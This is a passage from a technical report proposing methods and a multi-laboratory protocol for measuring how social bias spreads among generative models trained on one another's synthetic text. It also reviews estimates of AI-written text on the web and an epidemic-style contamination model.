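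Bias in several generators is a harder problem than the loss of one rare group in a single line of models. For the diffusion models, the team tracked counts from 0 to 48, which gives 49 possible states. Four generators would have 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, joint states, and counting men's and women's biographies separately would add more. Simulating random paths would avoid a table of that size, but the method has not been tested on model ecosystems.

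It may also fail when each model continues from its predecessor's weights, because a trait can then build up in the weights without changing the counts. Forecasts therefore work best for choosing conditions when every model restarts from the same point, and a sample of the forecasts should be checked against runs of the full ecosystem.

### Cutting a link or swapping a generator

A laboratory that finds a growing bias can trace it by changing one part of the ecosystem and running it again. The simplest change is to cut one link. In the earlier example of two companies, with a mixing fraction of 0.5 and no errors, A settled at a gap of 0.20 and B at 0.40. If A replaces B's text with its own output, A's gap falls to 0, the level in its human data. B's gap falls to 0.30, even though its sources haven't changed, because it now learns from a less biased A.

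The result depends on what replaces B's text in A's training data. Suppose that every generator adds 0.05 to the gap in its training data, so that A's gap settles at 0.30 in the linked pair. If A's own output replaces B's text, A's gap falls to 0.10, and the laboratory would attribute 0.20 to the link. If more of A's human text replaces it, the gap falls to 0.05, and the laboratory would attribute 0.25 to the link. The extra 0.05 comes from A's lower mixing fraction.

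The timing of the cut also changes what it measures. Cutting the link before the first round measures the effect of everything that passed through it, while cutting it after round 5 measures only the link's continuing influence. By then, A's stored text, and perhaps its weights, already contain what A learned from B.

Cutting a link misses any influence that passes through other generators. In the three-generator ring, B never trained on C's text, yet C's bias gave B a gap of 0.09 through A. Swapping C for a generator with the same base model but unbiased human data would reduce B's gap to 0, showing that the gap came from C. A swap also keeps the graph and the amount of text constant, so it is usually the better test of where a bias came from. The replacement has to match the original in everything except the bias, since swapping in a model from another family may change the result for reasons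 unrelated to the bias.

Both methods need replicates of the original and the altered ecosystem. The laboratory can pair them by using the same seeds and the same human biographies in each. It should also measure every generator after the change, since a swap that narrows the gap in one may widen it in another.

### Provenance labels and watermarks

A laboratory can try to trace a bias through records of the text, which is less expensive than running new ecosystems. A *provenance label* records which generator wrote a document, in which round, from which prompt and with what settings. This information is easy to record in a closed experiment. With it, the laboratory can calculate how much of each generator's training text came from each source and how biased that text was.

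Labels identify the last author of a text, which may not be where its bias began. In the two-company example, half of A's training text has B's label. But B learned partly from A, so some of B's influence on A originated with A. At equilibrium, B's human data has a weight of only one-third in A's bias, and A's own human data has a weight of two-thirds. To calculate these weights, the laboratory needs the labels, the interaction graph for every round, and a model of how the generators learn. The linear rule makes the calculation easy, but real generators may not follow it.

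Watermarks could help when labels are missing. If each generator leaves a different statistical mark, a detector can estimate which one produced a text. A generator trained on marked text may also reproduce some of the mark in its own output. However, short biographies may contain too few words for reliable detection. Because watermarking alters a model's choice of words, the experiment also needs a control without a watermark.

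A mark shows that text passed from B to A but doesn't show that the text made A biased. B's biographies carry the same mark whether they describe men or women, and would carry it even if they were fair. In Wang's epidemic model, filtering watermarked text reduces contamination more than provenance tracking does, but that ranking follows from assumed removal rates and is irrelevant to tracing. Labels and watermarks can suggest which links to cut or which generators to swap, but they can't replace those experiments.

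### When removal effects do not add up

Even a perfect set of removal experiments may not divide a bias neatly among its sources. Suppose a laboratory measures the gap in generator C with and without text from A and B, and replaces any text it removes with equally long human text from one unbiased collection. The figures here are invented:

| Sources of C's synthetic text | Gap in C |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
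| A only | 0.16 |
| B only | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.28 |

Sources A and B together raise the gap by 0.18. When both are present, removing only A lowers the gap by 0.14 and removing only B lowers it by 0.12. These reductions add up to 0.26, which is more than the 0.18 increase. When neither is present, adding only A raises the gap by 0.06 and adding only B raises it by 0.04, for a total of just 0.10.

The totals differ because 0.08 of the increase appears only when both sources are present. C might, for example, start leaving out women's qualifications only once the omission is common enough in its training text. Removing either source eliminates this joint effect, so the removal total includes it twice, while the total from adding each source alone omits it.

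The *Shapley share*, a method from game theory, averages what each source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive. A adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.14 if it comes second, so its share is 0.10. B adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.12 if it comes second, so its share is 0.08. The shares add up to 0.18, the combined effect of both sources.

They do so by splitting the joint effect equally, which is a convention. The measurements don't show that A and B are equally responsible for it. The removal effect of 0.14 is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to drop A's text while keeping B's. Shapley shares are more useful for summarising how much each source contributed overall.

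The number of combinations doubles with each additional source, so six sources have 64, but the half-fraction can reduce this work. With two sources, the Shapley share equals the average effect that a factorial experiment measures. A raises the gap by 0.06 without B and by 0.14 with B, so its share is 0.10. With more sources, the share and the average effect still agree as long as no effect requires three or more sources at once. A laboratory that accepts this assumption could treat each of six sources as a two-setting variable, present or absent, and estimate all six shares from 32 conditions.

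Ranking the sources can take more replicates than showing that they have an effect. In this example, A's share exceeds B's by 0.02, which is also the difference between the gap with only A and the gap with only B. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 between replicates, this difference is 0.4 standard deviations, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 100 ecosystems in each of those two conditions.

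## Write a shared protocol and divide the work among groups

Running 128 ecosystems and their controls is too much work for most laboratories unless the models are very small. Eight groups could divide the work, but only if they all run the same experiment, which is difficult. In 2024, three government institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics test and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. A joint experiment on bias can borrow rules from other coordinated projects that have faced this problem and several others.

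### A small core that everyone runs

Climate scientists compare their models through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same simulations and publish the output. Each centre must run a small core set and can choose what else to run. The core set includes a control simulation under pre-industrial conditions and one in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples.

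CMIP took on too many extra projects in its sixth phase. The organisers endorsed 22, each with its own requests for simulations and data (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025, *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*). Together, the requests came to look like one enormous assignment, which centres were eager to finish in time for the next UN climate assessment. For the seventh phase, the organisers enlarged the core slightly, picked a short list of optional experiments for the following assessment, and let the other projects set their own timetables.

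A joint bias experiment needs the same split between core and extras, so that a group with one graphics card can contribute by running only the core. Dunne and colleagues also advise organisers to try an experiment on at least one model before asking others to join. One group could run ten pilot ecosystems to find faults in the instructions and get a first estimate of the variation between replicates.

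The comparison with climate science no longer holds once laboratories exchange text. CMIP's centres use the same input data but don't need each other's output to run the core experiments, so one centre's delay or mistake doesn't affect the others' simulations. In an ecosystem spread over several laboratories, a late or faulty batch of text would delay or spoil the next round for everyone.

### Fixed materials and free methods

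Since 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared search systems through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Every team searches the same documents for answers to the same queries. Judging every document would take too long, so the organisers pool the highest-ranked results from the teams, and human assessors judge only that pool. The organisers then score every team against the same judgments. But documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for finding a good document that the earlier ones missed.

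The groups in a bias experiment could likewise pool random samples of biographies from every laboratory and give them all to the same labellers. The labellers would need a fresh sample each round, because generators keep writing new text, whereas TREC's teams search a fixed collection. Labels from round 1 might not cover a form of bias that first appears in round 6.

Two language model training competitions fix the resources and let entrants choose their methods. In DataComp-LM, entrants select documents from a fixed collection of web text, then train a model on them with a standard recipe at one of several sizes. BabyLM limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer, roughly what a child hears while growing up, and leaves most other choices to them.

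DataComp-LM's standard sizes are worth copying because they let small laboratories join the same experiment as large ones, although a result may hold only for the one recipe used. BabyLM's organisers at first limited only the number of words, so entrants could train on the same words repeatedly. In the 2024 round scores rose with the amount of computing, so the organisers later limited the number of passes too. A joint protocol has to fix both the documents and the number of training steps. Neither competition is a feedback loop, because no entrant's model writes training data for the other entrants' next models.

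### Output that becomes the next round's data

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest precedent for passing generated text between institutions. Some teams built generators to summarise news articles, and others built detectors to distinguish these summaries from human ones. NIST collected the generators' summaries, checked their format and mixed them with human summaries to make the detectors' next test set. NIST made the first test set before any team had submitted a summary, so it used summaries it had generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each generator team had to sign a data transfer agreement because NIST would pass the team's summaries to the detector teams.

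A joint experiment should copy this arrangement, in which one neutral organisation checks all the text and has permission to share it. But NIST had trouble keeping participants. Of 172 registered entrants, only 6 generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. Half the generator teams left after the first round, and the number of detector teams fell to 8 and then to 6. The detectors' scores rose over the three rounds, which Iyer and colleagues take as a sign that the detectors improved. However, the test sets changed between rounds, and the scores may have risen partly because weaker teams left.

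The teams also contributed very unequal amounts of text, with one supplying 12 of the 27 first-round sets of summaries. In a feedback loop, that team's generator would have become the dominant source, so a joint experiment needs a quota for each generator. NIST's software also screened the summaries for toxic language and removed or flagged what it found. A bias experiment should record the text such a screen would remove, but keep it in the data unless the screen is one of the conditions under test.

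The generators produced the detectors' test data, but no generator trained on another's text. The teams could also redesign their systems between rounds, so any change reflects their decisions as well as the data.

### The same test with different scores

The three institutes that disagreed over the mathematics test were taking part in the first joint exercise of an international network of government AI institutes. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how teams from the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The US and Singapore teams gave it the same eight worked examples. When the three teams compared their code and logs, they found that they had used different methods to extract answers from the model's output and different limits on output length. After they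 fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US team's 96.4% and the UK team's 94.8%.

An error of that size could hide the effects that a joint bias experiment is meant to measure, which may be as small as two points. It would also be harder to fix than it was for the institutes, which could correct their code and score the same model again. In a feedback loop, text cut short in round 2 would enter the training data for round 3, and the group would have to repeat everything from there. The group should also follow the institutes' suggestions to register experiments in advance and agree on how to report negative results.

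Later exercises made more use of each member's strengths. In the second, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two models in ten languages, which required 6,000 newly translated prompts. The third, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested AI agents that can use tools such as email and payment systems. Singapore ran the main tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other members used shared guides to label the results in languages they knew. Three members ran the models in the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

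Central testing avoids differences between laboratories' software, but any mistake by the central laboratory affects every result. Even with shared guides, some annotators forced a pass or fail on borderline cases, while others marked them "not applicable". Singapore kept the verdicts of model judges off the main annotation sheets so that they would not influence the annotators, which is a good rule for labelling biographies too. The main limitation is that the reported results come from one run per model and language, with 156 tasks each. Here too, the models did not learn between tests.

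### A specimen protocol

The protocol below uses the six variables and 32 conditions of the half-fraction design. It adds an *anchor condition*, which every group runs identically. If one group's anchor results differ from the other groups' by more than chance would explain, something in its set-up is probably wrong.

| Item | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Question | One of four generators starts with human biographies that have a qualifications gap. Does exchanging text widen the gap in the other three? |
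| Primary measure | The average gap in those three after round 10, minus their average after round 0 (one number per ecosystem) |
| Human training text | One frozen collection, with a published list that assigns different biographies to each replicate |
| Held-out text | New biographies, which a neutral holder keeps private until all runs end |
| Starting checkpoints | One small open-weight model, plus three similar ones from other families, all as fixed files |
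| Core conditions | The anchor, an isolated version of it and a human-only control, with three replicates of each in every group |
| Anchor settings | Shared pool, mixing fraction of 0.5, latest synthetic text only, simultaneous updates, random selection, four copies of one model |
| Assigned conditions | 16 of the 32 linked conditions, once each, and eight isolated controls |
| Random seeds | A published list, with the same seed for a linked ecosystem and its isolated version, and no replacement seeds |
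| Stopping rule | Ten rounds, even if the text becomes unreadable; after a crash, the group repeats the round with the same seed |
| Records | One manifest entry per synthetic document |
| Changes | An entry in a public log before any further run |

Across eight groups, the core comes to 24 linked anchors, 24 isolated versions and 24 human-only controls. Comparing the 24 linked ecosystems with the 24 isolated ones gives about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. The groups could therefore answer the main question with the core alone, at least for a large effect. They could also use the human-only controls for a first test of warning signals, though 24 are too few to measure a false-alarm rate precisely.

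The anchor alone won't catch every software fault. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4 points between replicates, three anchors would expose a 6-point error in one group's results only about 70% of the time. A better check is for every group to score the same file of 1,000 finished biographies before any training starts. The scores have to match exactly, so even a small difference in how the groups read the text would show up. Each group can then train one generator for one round from the same seed. The results should be close but may differ slightly, because graphics cards can round numbers differently.

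Fixing the number of rounds stops a group from ending a run when the gap looks largest. Ecosystems that produce nonsense have to continue as well, because dropping them would leave only the ones that stayed coherent. One early look at the results does little harm. After the core runs, a statistician who doesn't know which ecosystems were linked could check whether the replicates vary more than expected and, if so, ask for more runs.

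### One entry in the manifest

The manifest is a file that records where every synthetic document came from and what happened to it. Researchers have no obvious standard to adopt for it. In the overview of their survey of model-generated data, Zhang and colleagues list a provenance measure for images and video but none for text, and they name the evaluation of feedback loops as future work. An entry might look like this:

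```json
{
  "document_id": "G3-E017-R04-B-01582",
  "group": 3,
  "ecosystem": 17,
  "round": 4,
  "generator": "B",
  "checkpoint_checksum": "9f2c51e1",
  "software_version": "1.2.0",
  "prompt_id": "P-0418",
  "temperature": 1.0,
  "seed": 730211,
  "text_checksum": "41ab037d",
  "filters": [
    {"name": "random_selection", "version": "1.0", "kept": true}
  ],
  "trained_on_by": ["A", "D"],
  "used_in_round": 5
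}
```

Generator B wrote this biography in round 4, the filter kept it, and generators A and D trained on it in round 5. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Real checksums are longer than the ones shown here. Rejected documents also need entries, with "kept" set to false, so that researchers can compare the text before and after selection.

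If each generator writes 2,000 documents per round, the full experiment will produce about 19 million entries, too many to check by eye. Even short examples can contain mistakes. In the plan for its next text challenge, NIST (2026) spells one field "truthfullness" in a sample input file and "truthfulness" in a sample output file, and stores its value as text in the first and a number in the second. The groups should therefore share a program that rejects any manifest with a missing, misspelled or wrongly formatted field.

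### Dividing 128 ecosystems among eight groups

The simplest division would give each group four of the 32 conditions and all four replicates of each. But if a group's software added two points to every gap, nobody could tell that error from the effect of the group's conditions. If a group left, the study would lose all four of that group's conditions.

Spreading each condition over four groups is safer. The 32 conditions divide into two sets of 16 according to the first three variables (the graph, the mixing fraction and the treatment of old synthetic text). Set 1 contains the conditions with zero or two of these variables at their second setting, and set 2 contains those with one or three. In each pair of groups, one runs set 1 and the other runs set 2, so four pairs provide the four replicates.

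| Group | Replicate | Conditions | Linked ecosystems | Shared job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Set 1 | 16 | Training software |
| 2 | 1 | Set 2 | 16 | Scoring software |
| 3 | 2 | Set 1 | 16 | Human labelling |
| 4 | 2 | Set 2 | 16 | Human labelling |
| 5 | 3 | Set 1 | 16 | Manifest checks |
| 6 | 3 | Set 2 | 16 | A second version of the training software |
| 7 | 4 | Set 1 | 16 | Ecosystems split between laboratories |
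| 8 | 4 | Set 2 | 16 | Statistical analysis |

Within each group, every variable is at its first setting in eight ecosystems and at its second in the other eight. A fault that adds two points to all of a group's gaps therefore cancels out when researchers compare the two settings. It also cancels out of the pairwise interactions. However, researchers can no longer distinguish the joint effect of the first three variables from a difference between the odd-numbered and even-numbered groups. This is a small loss, because the half-fraction design already mixes that effect with the joint effect of the other three variables.

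Each group runs 33 ecosystems, including its nine core ecosystems and eight isolated controls, for a total of 1,320 trainings. These would take about 26 hours on one graphics card at the speed of Xiangyu Wang's GPT-2 experiment, or 3,960 GPU-hours if each training took three hours.

### Who holds the hidden test data

The group that holds the hidden biographies should not run any ecosystem or supply any generator, because it would then have an interest in the results. A standards body or a university outside the experiment could hold them. In NIST's 2026 plan, teams package their software and models as containers, which NIST runs on its own servers, and the teams never see the test data.

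For the bias experiment, each group could send the holder a copy of every generator after every round. The holder would run each copy on the hidden prompts and score the text it produces. The copies would take up about 12 terabytes if each model has 500 million parameters, which is manageable.

Some of NIST's other rules would not suit this experiment. In the pilot, NIST let teams see their scores between rounds so that they could improve. A group that sees a gap growing may be tempted to intervene, so the holder should keep the scores secret until all the ecosystems have finished. NIST also reserves the right not to release its full test data, but outsiders will need the hidden biographies to check the bias scores. Before the experiment begins, the holder should get permission from the people described in the biographies to share them.

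NIST requires teams to fix their sampling settings so that, where possible, the same input gives the same output. The groups can do this with fixed seeds rather than a low temperature, because a low temperature would remove rare content.

### Exchanges, delays and departures

Most ecosystems should stay inside one laboratory so that groups don't have to wait for each other. If four groups each host one generator, and each delivers its text on time in 95% of rounds, only about 13% of their ecosystems would finish ten rounds without a delay. A few ecosystems split across groups are still worth running, because real companies use different hardware and software, which might affect how bias spreads.

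In a split ecosystem, each group would upload its text and manifest to a central hub, as in the NIST pilot. The hub would run the format checks, take the same number of documents from every generator, and use a published seed to draw the next training sets. It would then release all the sets at the same time.

If one batch is late, the whole ecosystem should wait. Continuing with the late generator's previous text would turn a simultaneous update into a staggered one, which is a different condition. After an agreed limit, perhaps two weeks, another group could take over the late generator from its last archived checkpoint. If that is impossible, the groups should report the ecosystem as incomplete and publish the completed rounds.

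A group that has to change its software should finish its current ecosystem with the old version if it safely can. Before starting another, it should use the new version to score the common file again and repeat one anchor run. CMIP has a useful rule that centres publicly record errors in published data before they withdraw or replace anything. When CMIP wrote its guidance, it was still discussing a central public record of departures from the protocol. A joint experiment should set one up before the first run, since people may not remember small changes a year later.

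If one group leaves before running anything, 16 conditions drop from four replicates to three, and the smallest average effect that the design can reliably detect rises only from 0.50 to 0.53 standard deviations. If half the groups leave, as half of NIST's generator teams did, it rises to 0.70. The worst case would be losing all four odd-numbered or all four even-numbered groups, because researchers could then no longer separate, for example, the effect of the graph from the joint effect of the mixing fraction and the treatment of old text. To guard against this, the coordinator should reserve some computing time and first replace missing groups in whichever set, odd or even, has fewer groups left.

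### The same code or different code

The mathematics test is a good argument for strict uniformity, because the institutes did not intend to differ and the differences only obscured the result. But if eight groups run the same program, they will all reproduce any bug in it, so even perfect agreement between them would be weak evidence that the result is right.

Varying methods between groups on purpose can show how much a result depends on one method. The same three institutes also gave Llama a reading test, this time with deliberately different prompts. The scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100, and the highest came from the team that put the most effort into its prompt. Any one of these scores, reported alone, would have given a false impression of precision. In the third exercise, France tried a different prompt for the model judge and Korea varied the temperature, but both kept these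 tests separate from the main safety findings.

CMIP's organisers faced a similar choice over models. More than 100 took part in the sixth phase, many of them closely related, and the organisers considered selecting a smaller set in advance to save computing. They decided against it, partly because related models can behave very differently. Two models with nearly the same atmospheric component, CESM2 and NorESM2-LM, had climate sensitivities of 5.2 and 2.5 degrees, among the highest and lowest in the whole project. (Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles.)

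A first bias experiment should put uniformity ahead of variety in the core and the assigned conditions, because the expected effects are small. Groups can add variety where it won't obscure those effects. Group 6, for example, could write its own training software from the written protocol alone and use it to run extra anchors. If its results differ from those of the common software, either one of the programs has a fault or the protocol omits something important. Other groups could then try new languages, larger models or different prompts as optional extras.

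### Open or restricted data

Publishing all the text would let outsiders repeat the scoring instead of having to trust the groups' measurements. They could also catch mistakes and look for biases that the groups never thought to measure.

The experiment would produce millions of synthetic biographies, many of them biased by design. If they appeared on an ordinary web page, developers might scrape them into training data, which would add to the problem under study. Labels and warnings might not survive copying. Screening wouldn't make the text safe either, because stereotypes can survive it, as they did in the stories that Cho and colleagues filtered. The synthetic biographies also pose a privacy risk, because the human biographies describe real people and the generators may repeat their details.

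The groups could publish the code, the scores and the manifest, and give researchers the text on request under a data agreement like the ones NIST uses. They should encrypt the text files so that web scrapers can't read them. Restricting access slows down criticism, and somebody has to answer requests for years after the grant ends. Whoever decides on access should be independent of the groups, because applicants may want to challenge the groups' work.

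### Academic models or company participation

Small academic models are the practical choice for a first experiment because every group can retrain them from the same files. But they may not behave like the much larger models that companies sell, and academics don't know what mixtures of human and synthetic text those companies use.

Companies could supply both the models and that knowledge, but they also have an interest in the results and may want to keep details secret. Seah and colleagues, for instance, call the two agents they tested "Model A" and "Model B" and describe them only in general terms, such as their relative size, whether their weights are open and what their developers say about language support. Keeping models anonymous in this way might make it easier for companies to take part, but outside researchers could not repeat the experiment with the same models.

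The organiser's nationality can also restrict the choice of models. For security reasons, NIST's 2026 challenge admits only models of US origin and bars fine-tuned versions of non-US models. A similar rule would exclude Qwen and Mistral, which several of the bias studies described above used. An international experiment probably needs a host that can accept models from any country.

Academic groups could start alone and let companies join later. A company could run the anchor on its own models, inside its own network, and let an independent observer check the set-up and the scores. The company should commit to publishing the results before it sees them. Otherwise, companies whose models amplify bias could withhold their results, and the published results would understate the problem.

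### Who pays

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. The whole experiment takes 10,560 training runs, which would cost about $63,000 at three hours each and an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Larger models could cost far more. In climate science, CMIP (2026) puts the computing cost of one high-end simulation at roughly €25,000 per simulated year and recommends measuring such costs when planning experiments. The groups running the pilot ecosystems should therefore record computing time and energy use as well as bias.

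Labelling may cost more than computing. Suppose two people each spend a minute on ten biographies from every generator in every round. That comes to about 3,900 hours, or $97,000 at an assumed $25 an hour. Labelling only rounds 0, 5 and 10 would take about 1,060 hours but could miss changes in between. These figures exclude salaries for running the hub, maintaining the software and helping groups that get stuck.

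The groups could each pay their own share and start without waiting for a large grant. CMIP has largely been funded this way. But Dunne and colleagues report that, without structural funding, its centres, data providers and archives depend on national grants with different priorities, which makes continuous work difficult. A project office with full-time staff, set up in 2020, has helped with coordination. The centres also carry most of the cost, while the researchers who analyse their simulations get much of the credit. Dunne and colleagues recommend making the people who supply the data co-authors, especially on early papers, and a joint bias experiment could write this into its protocol.

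A central fund would let poorer groups take part and make groups less likely to drop out, but someone has to raise the money and decide who gets it. AI developers could afford to contribute, and they would benefit from knowing how bias spreads. Because they also have products to protect, they should give money or computing time to the fund as a whole and have no say over the conditions or the publication of results. If the money is limited, the hub, the test holder and the labellers should get it first, because the study can continue without one of the groups but every group depends on these three.

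## Judge whether the results apply to deployed models

In the specimen protocol, half of each generator's training text is synthetic because the groups agreed on that figure. No one sets this fraction for the web, and companies don't publish it for their own models. To apply a laboratory result to deployed models, a reader has to know how much of the web is AI text, how much of that text gets through developers' filters, and which models wrote it. Researchers have measured only the first at all well, and two recent estimates of it differ threefold.

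### How much AI text is online

For the largest study, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted every page whose text a language model had written or edited. Detectors wrongly flag some human pages and miss some AI pages, so the raw count needs correcting:

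*share flagged = AI share × detection rate + human share × false-alarm rate*

The main detector, an open model from Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, nearly all of which must be human-written. On benchmarks, it detected about 72.5% of fully AI-written English texts. At those rates, if it flagged 27% of pages, about 33% of all pages would contain AI text.

Visokay and colleagues used a fuller version of this correction, in which the error rates vary with language, type of site and length of text. They estimated the AI share of all pages at about 24% in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. That interval looks too narrow. The detector caught only 36% of AI texts in a benchmark of other languages, and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages they had no test data for. By their own estimate, their second detector did little better than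 chance on web pages, so the result depends mainly on the first.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran the same Pangram model on 10,000 English pages per snapshot, but used a different threshold and did not correct for errors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites, using 15 pages of prose from each.

| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
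|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages on the most heavily linked sites | August 2026 | 11.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly AI-written prose | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

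The two figures for English pages, 32.8% and 10%, are hard to reconcile. Bestvater and colleagues' threshold flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also caught 72.5% of AI pages, correcting for its errors would raise their 10% estimate to only 13%. For the corrected estimate to reach 33%, the threshold would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages. The samples also differ, since Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Running both methods on the same pages would probably resolve the discrepancy.

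The 35% for recent pages is also uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random subset, according to the Pew Research Center, which published the study. Still, a developer who trains mainly on new pages will take in a larger share of AI text than one who uses the whole archive.

In tests, He and Govindan's method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. They call their 20.9% estimate a lower bound because their detector misses text from the newest models.

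### How much of it reaches training

Filters can raise or lower the share of AI text before training begins. All the pages that He and Govindan classified had passed the quality filter of Dolma, an open collection of training text, so the filter evidently lets through a good deal of AI text.

Other filters may even favour text written by language models. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the developers of the DataComp-LM filter used instruction data written by language models as examples of good text and raw web pages as examples of bad text. The filter for FineWeb-Edu, another open collection, was trained on quality scores assigned by a Llama model.

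Two companies that scrape the same web could train on very different mixtures of human and AI text if their filters differ. Suppose 24% of pages are AI text and a filter keeps 20% of the human pages. If it also keeps 30% of the AI pages, the filtered collection is 32% AI text. If it keeps only 10% of them, the share is 14%.

A developer can avoid most AI text by using old archives. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a pool collected before 2023 probably contains little of it, but a model trained only on that pool would have no information about later events. For recent text, *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that developers must assume any large crawl contains an unknown amount of AI text. It also notes that the usual remedy, keeping human data, works only if developers can identify which data is human.

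Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, and some small open projects disclose it. *IMU-1* (2026) lists synthetic textbooks among its model's sources. In the first stage of training, textbooks needed a quality score above 2.0 to be included, while web text needed a score above 2.75.

*From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German-first model whose training data passed through a filter trained on a Mistral model's scores for 1.4 million web documents. The Mistral model's preferences can therefore shape the German-first model even if people wrote every document the filter keeps. An interaction graph that records only the exchange of text would omit this link.

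The largest companies no longer publish details of their training data, so a reader can estimate what is on the web but can't calculate the mixing fraction for the latest Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### Whose text it is

To draw the interaction graph of the real web, researchers would also need to know which model wrote each page. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked language models to name the company behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. The guessing models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. A web survey using this method would attribute much of Kimi's text to Claude, so the arrows in the graph would have the wrong weights.

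Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason for these mistakes. Similarity alone can't establish that, because models with shared ancestry or similar alignment training can write alike without any exchange between them. The judging model may also default to a famous name when its confidence is low. Similarity also doesn't show which model learned from which. If A and B write alike, A may have learned from B, B from A, or both from C.

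Anthropic based its accusation against Moonshot on a different kind of evidence, records of accounts and exchanges. When outsiders lack such records, timing can help. Suppose B's first release has an odd habit that A's current model lacks. If A's next model has it and other companies' new models don't, an exchange between A and B becomes more likely, though the habit could still have come from a shared source.

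### The epidemic model

Xiangyu Wang tries to describe the whole ecosystem with one number, borrowed from the study of infectious disease. The framework has two populations, collections of training text (corpora) and generative models. A corpus or model counts as contaminated when its synthetic share is high enough to harm quality. Contaminated models contaminate corpora at the rate β_D, and contaminated corpora contaminate models at the rate β_M. Filtering cleans corpora at the rate γ_D, and retraining cleans models at the rate γ_M. Old corpora and models drop out at the rates μ_D and μ_M. All the rates are per month. In the version Wang recommends, cleaned corpora and models gradually become vulnerable again.

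The *reproduction number* is

*R₀ = √( β_D × β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )*

Above 1, a little contamination spreads until it reaches a lasting level. Below 1, it dies out. Wang's baseline values, with μ_D at 0.020 and μ_M at 0.030, give

*R₀ = √( 0.216 × 0.340 / [0.119 × 0.090] ) = √6.86 = 2.62*

The 6.86 under the root is the number of other models that one contaminated model would contaminate through corpora in an otherwise clean ecosystem. The root converts this into an average per step, since contamination spreads between models in two steps, from a model to a corpus and from that corpus to another model.

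| Wang's input or result | Optimistic | Baseline | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpora contaminated (β_D) | 0.201 | 0.216 | 0.231 |
| Models contaminated (β_M) | 0.240 | 0.340 | 0.380 |
| Corpora cleaned (γ_D) | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| Models cleaned (γ_M) | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| R₀ | 1.10 | 2.62 | 6.63 |

The range from 1.10 to 6.63 comes from the inputs Wang chose for each scenario. For example, the baseline γ_D is roughly the product of a detector's success rate (85%) and the share of platforms assumed to use one (12%). That product is a share of AI text caught, but the model uses it as a share of corpora cleaned every month. γ_D varies tenfold between the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios.

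The value of β_D is only slightly better supported. Wang fitted a growth rate to six data points for AI text on the web, which rise from 5% in January 2023 to a projected 74% in April 2025. The series gives 55% for January 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues' figures imply about 11%.

Wang then calculated β_D by adding the monthly growth, about 0.097, to γ_D and μ_D. If filtering removes more text, contamination must be faster to produce the same growth, so β_D must be recalculated when γ_D changes. The scenarios change γ_D without recalculating β_D. Recalculating it narrows the range to roughly 1.35 to 5.37.

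Wang acknowledges that this shortcut for β_D leaves out the second population. In the full equations, early contamination grows at a monthly rate *g* that satisfies

*(g + γ_D + μ_D)(g + γ_M + μ_M) = β_D × β_M*

With the baseline removal rates and the same growth of 0.097, R₀ is about 1.9 instead of 2.62. With the slower growth that Visokay and colleagues found after January 2025, it is about 1.4. Any positive growth gives a value above 1, so we can conclude little from all three scenarios exceeding 1 except that AI text has been spreading.

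The equations also assume that every model is equally influential. To check the equations, Wang simulated individual corpora and models. The equations accounted for about 97% of the variation over time, but only 29% when a fifth of the models had ten times the usual traffic. An industry with a few dominant companies is probably closer to the second case.

Wang rightly calls the calibration illustrative. The model is useful for deciding which rates to measure, but R₀ does not measure social bias, because two equally contaminated generative models can have very different gaps between men and women.

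### Is model collapse realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming collapse results depend on conditions no company would create. They expect computing power, data quantity and data quality to keep increasing, and synthetic text to accumulate alongside human text while the human share falls. Visokay and colleagues' figures support the last point. Schaeffer and colleagues predict no catastrophic or unlimited loss of performance under the conditions they expect.

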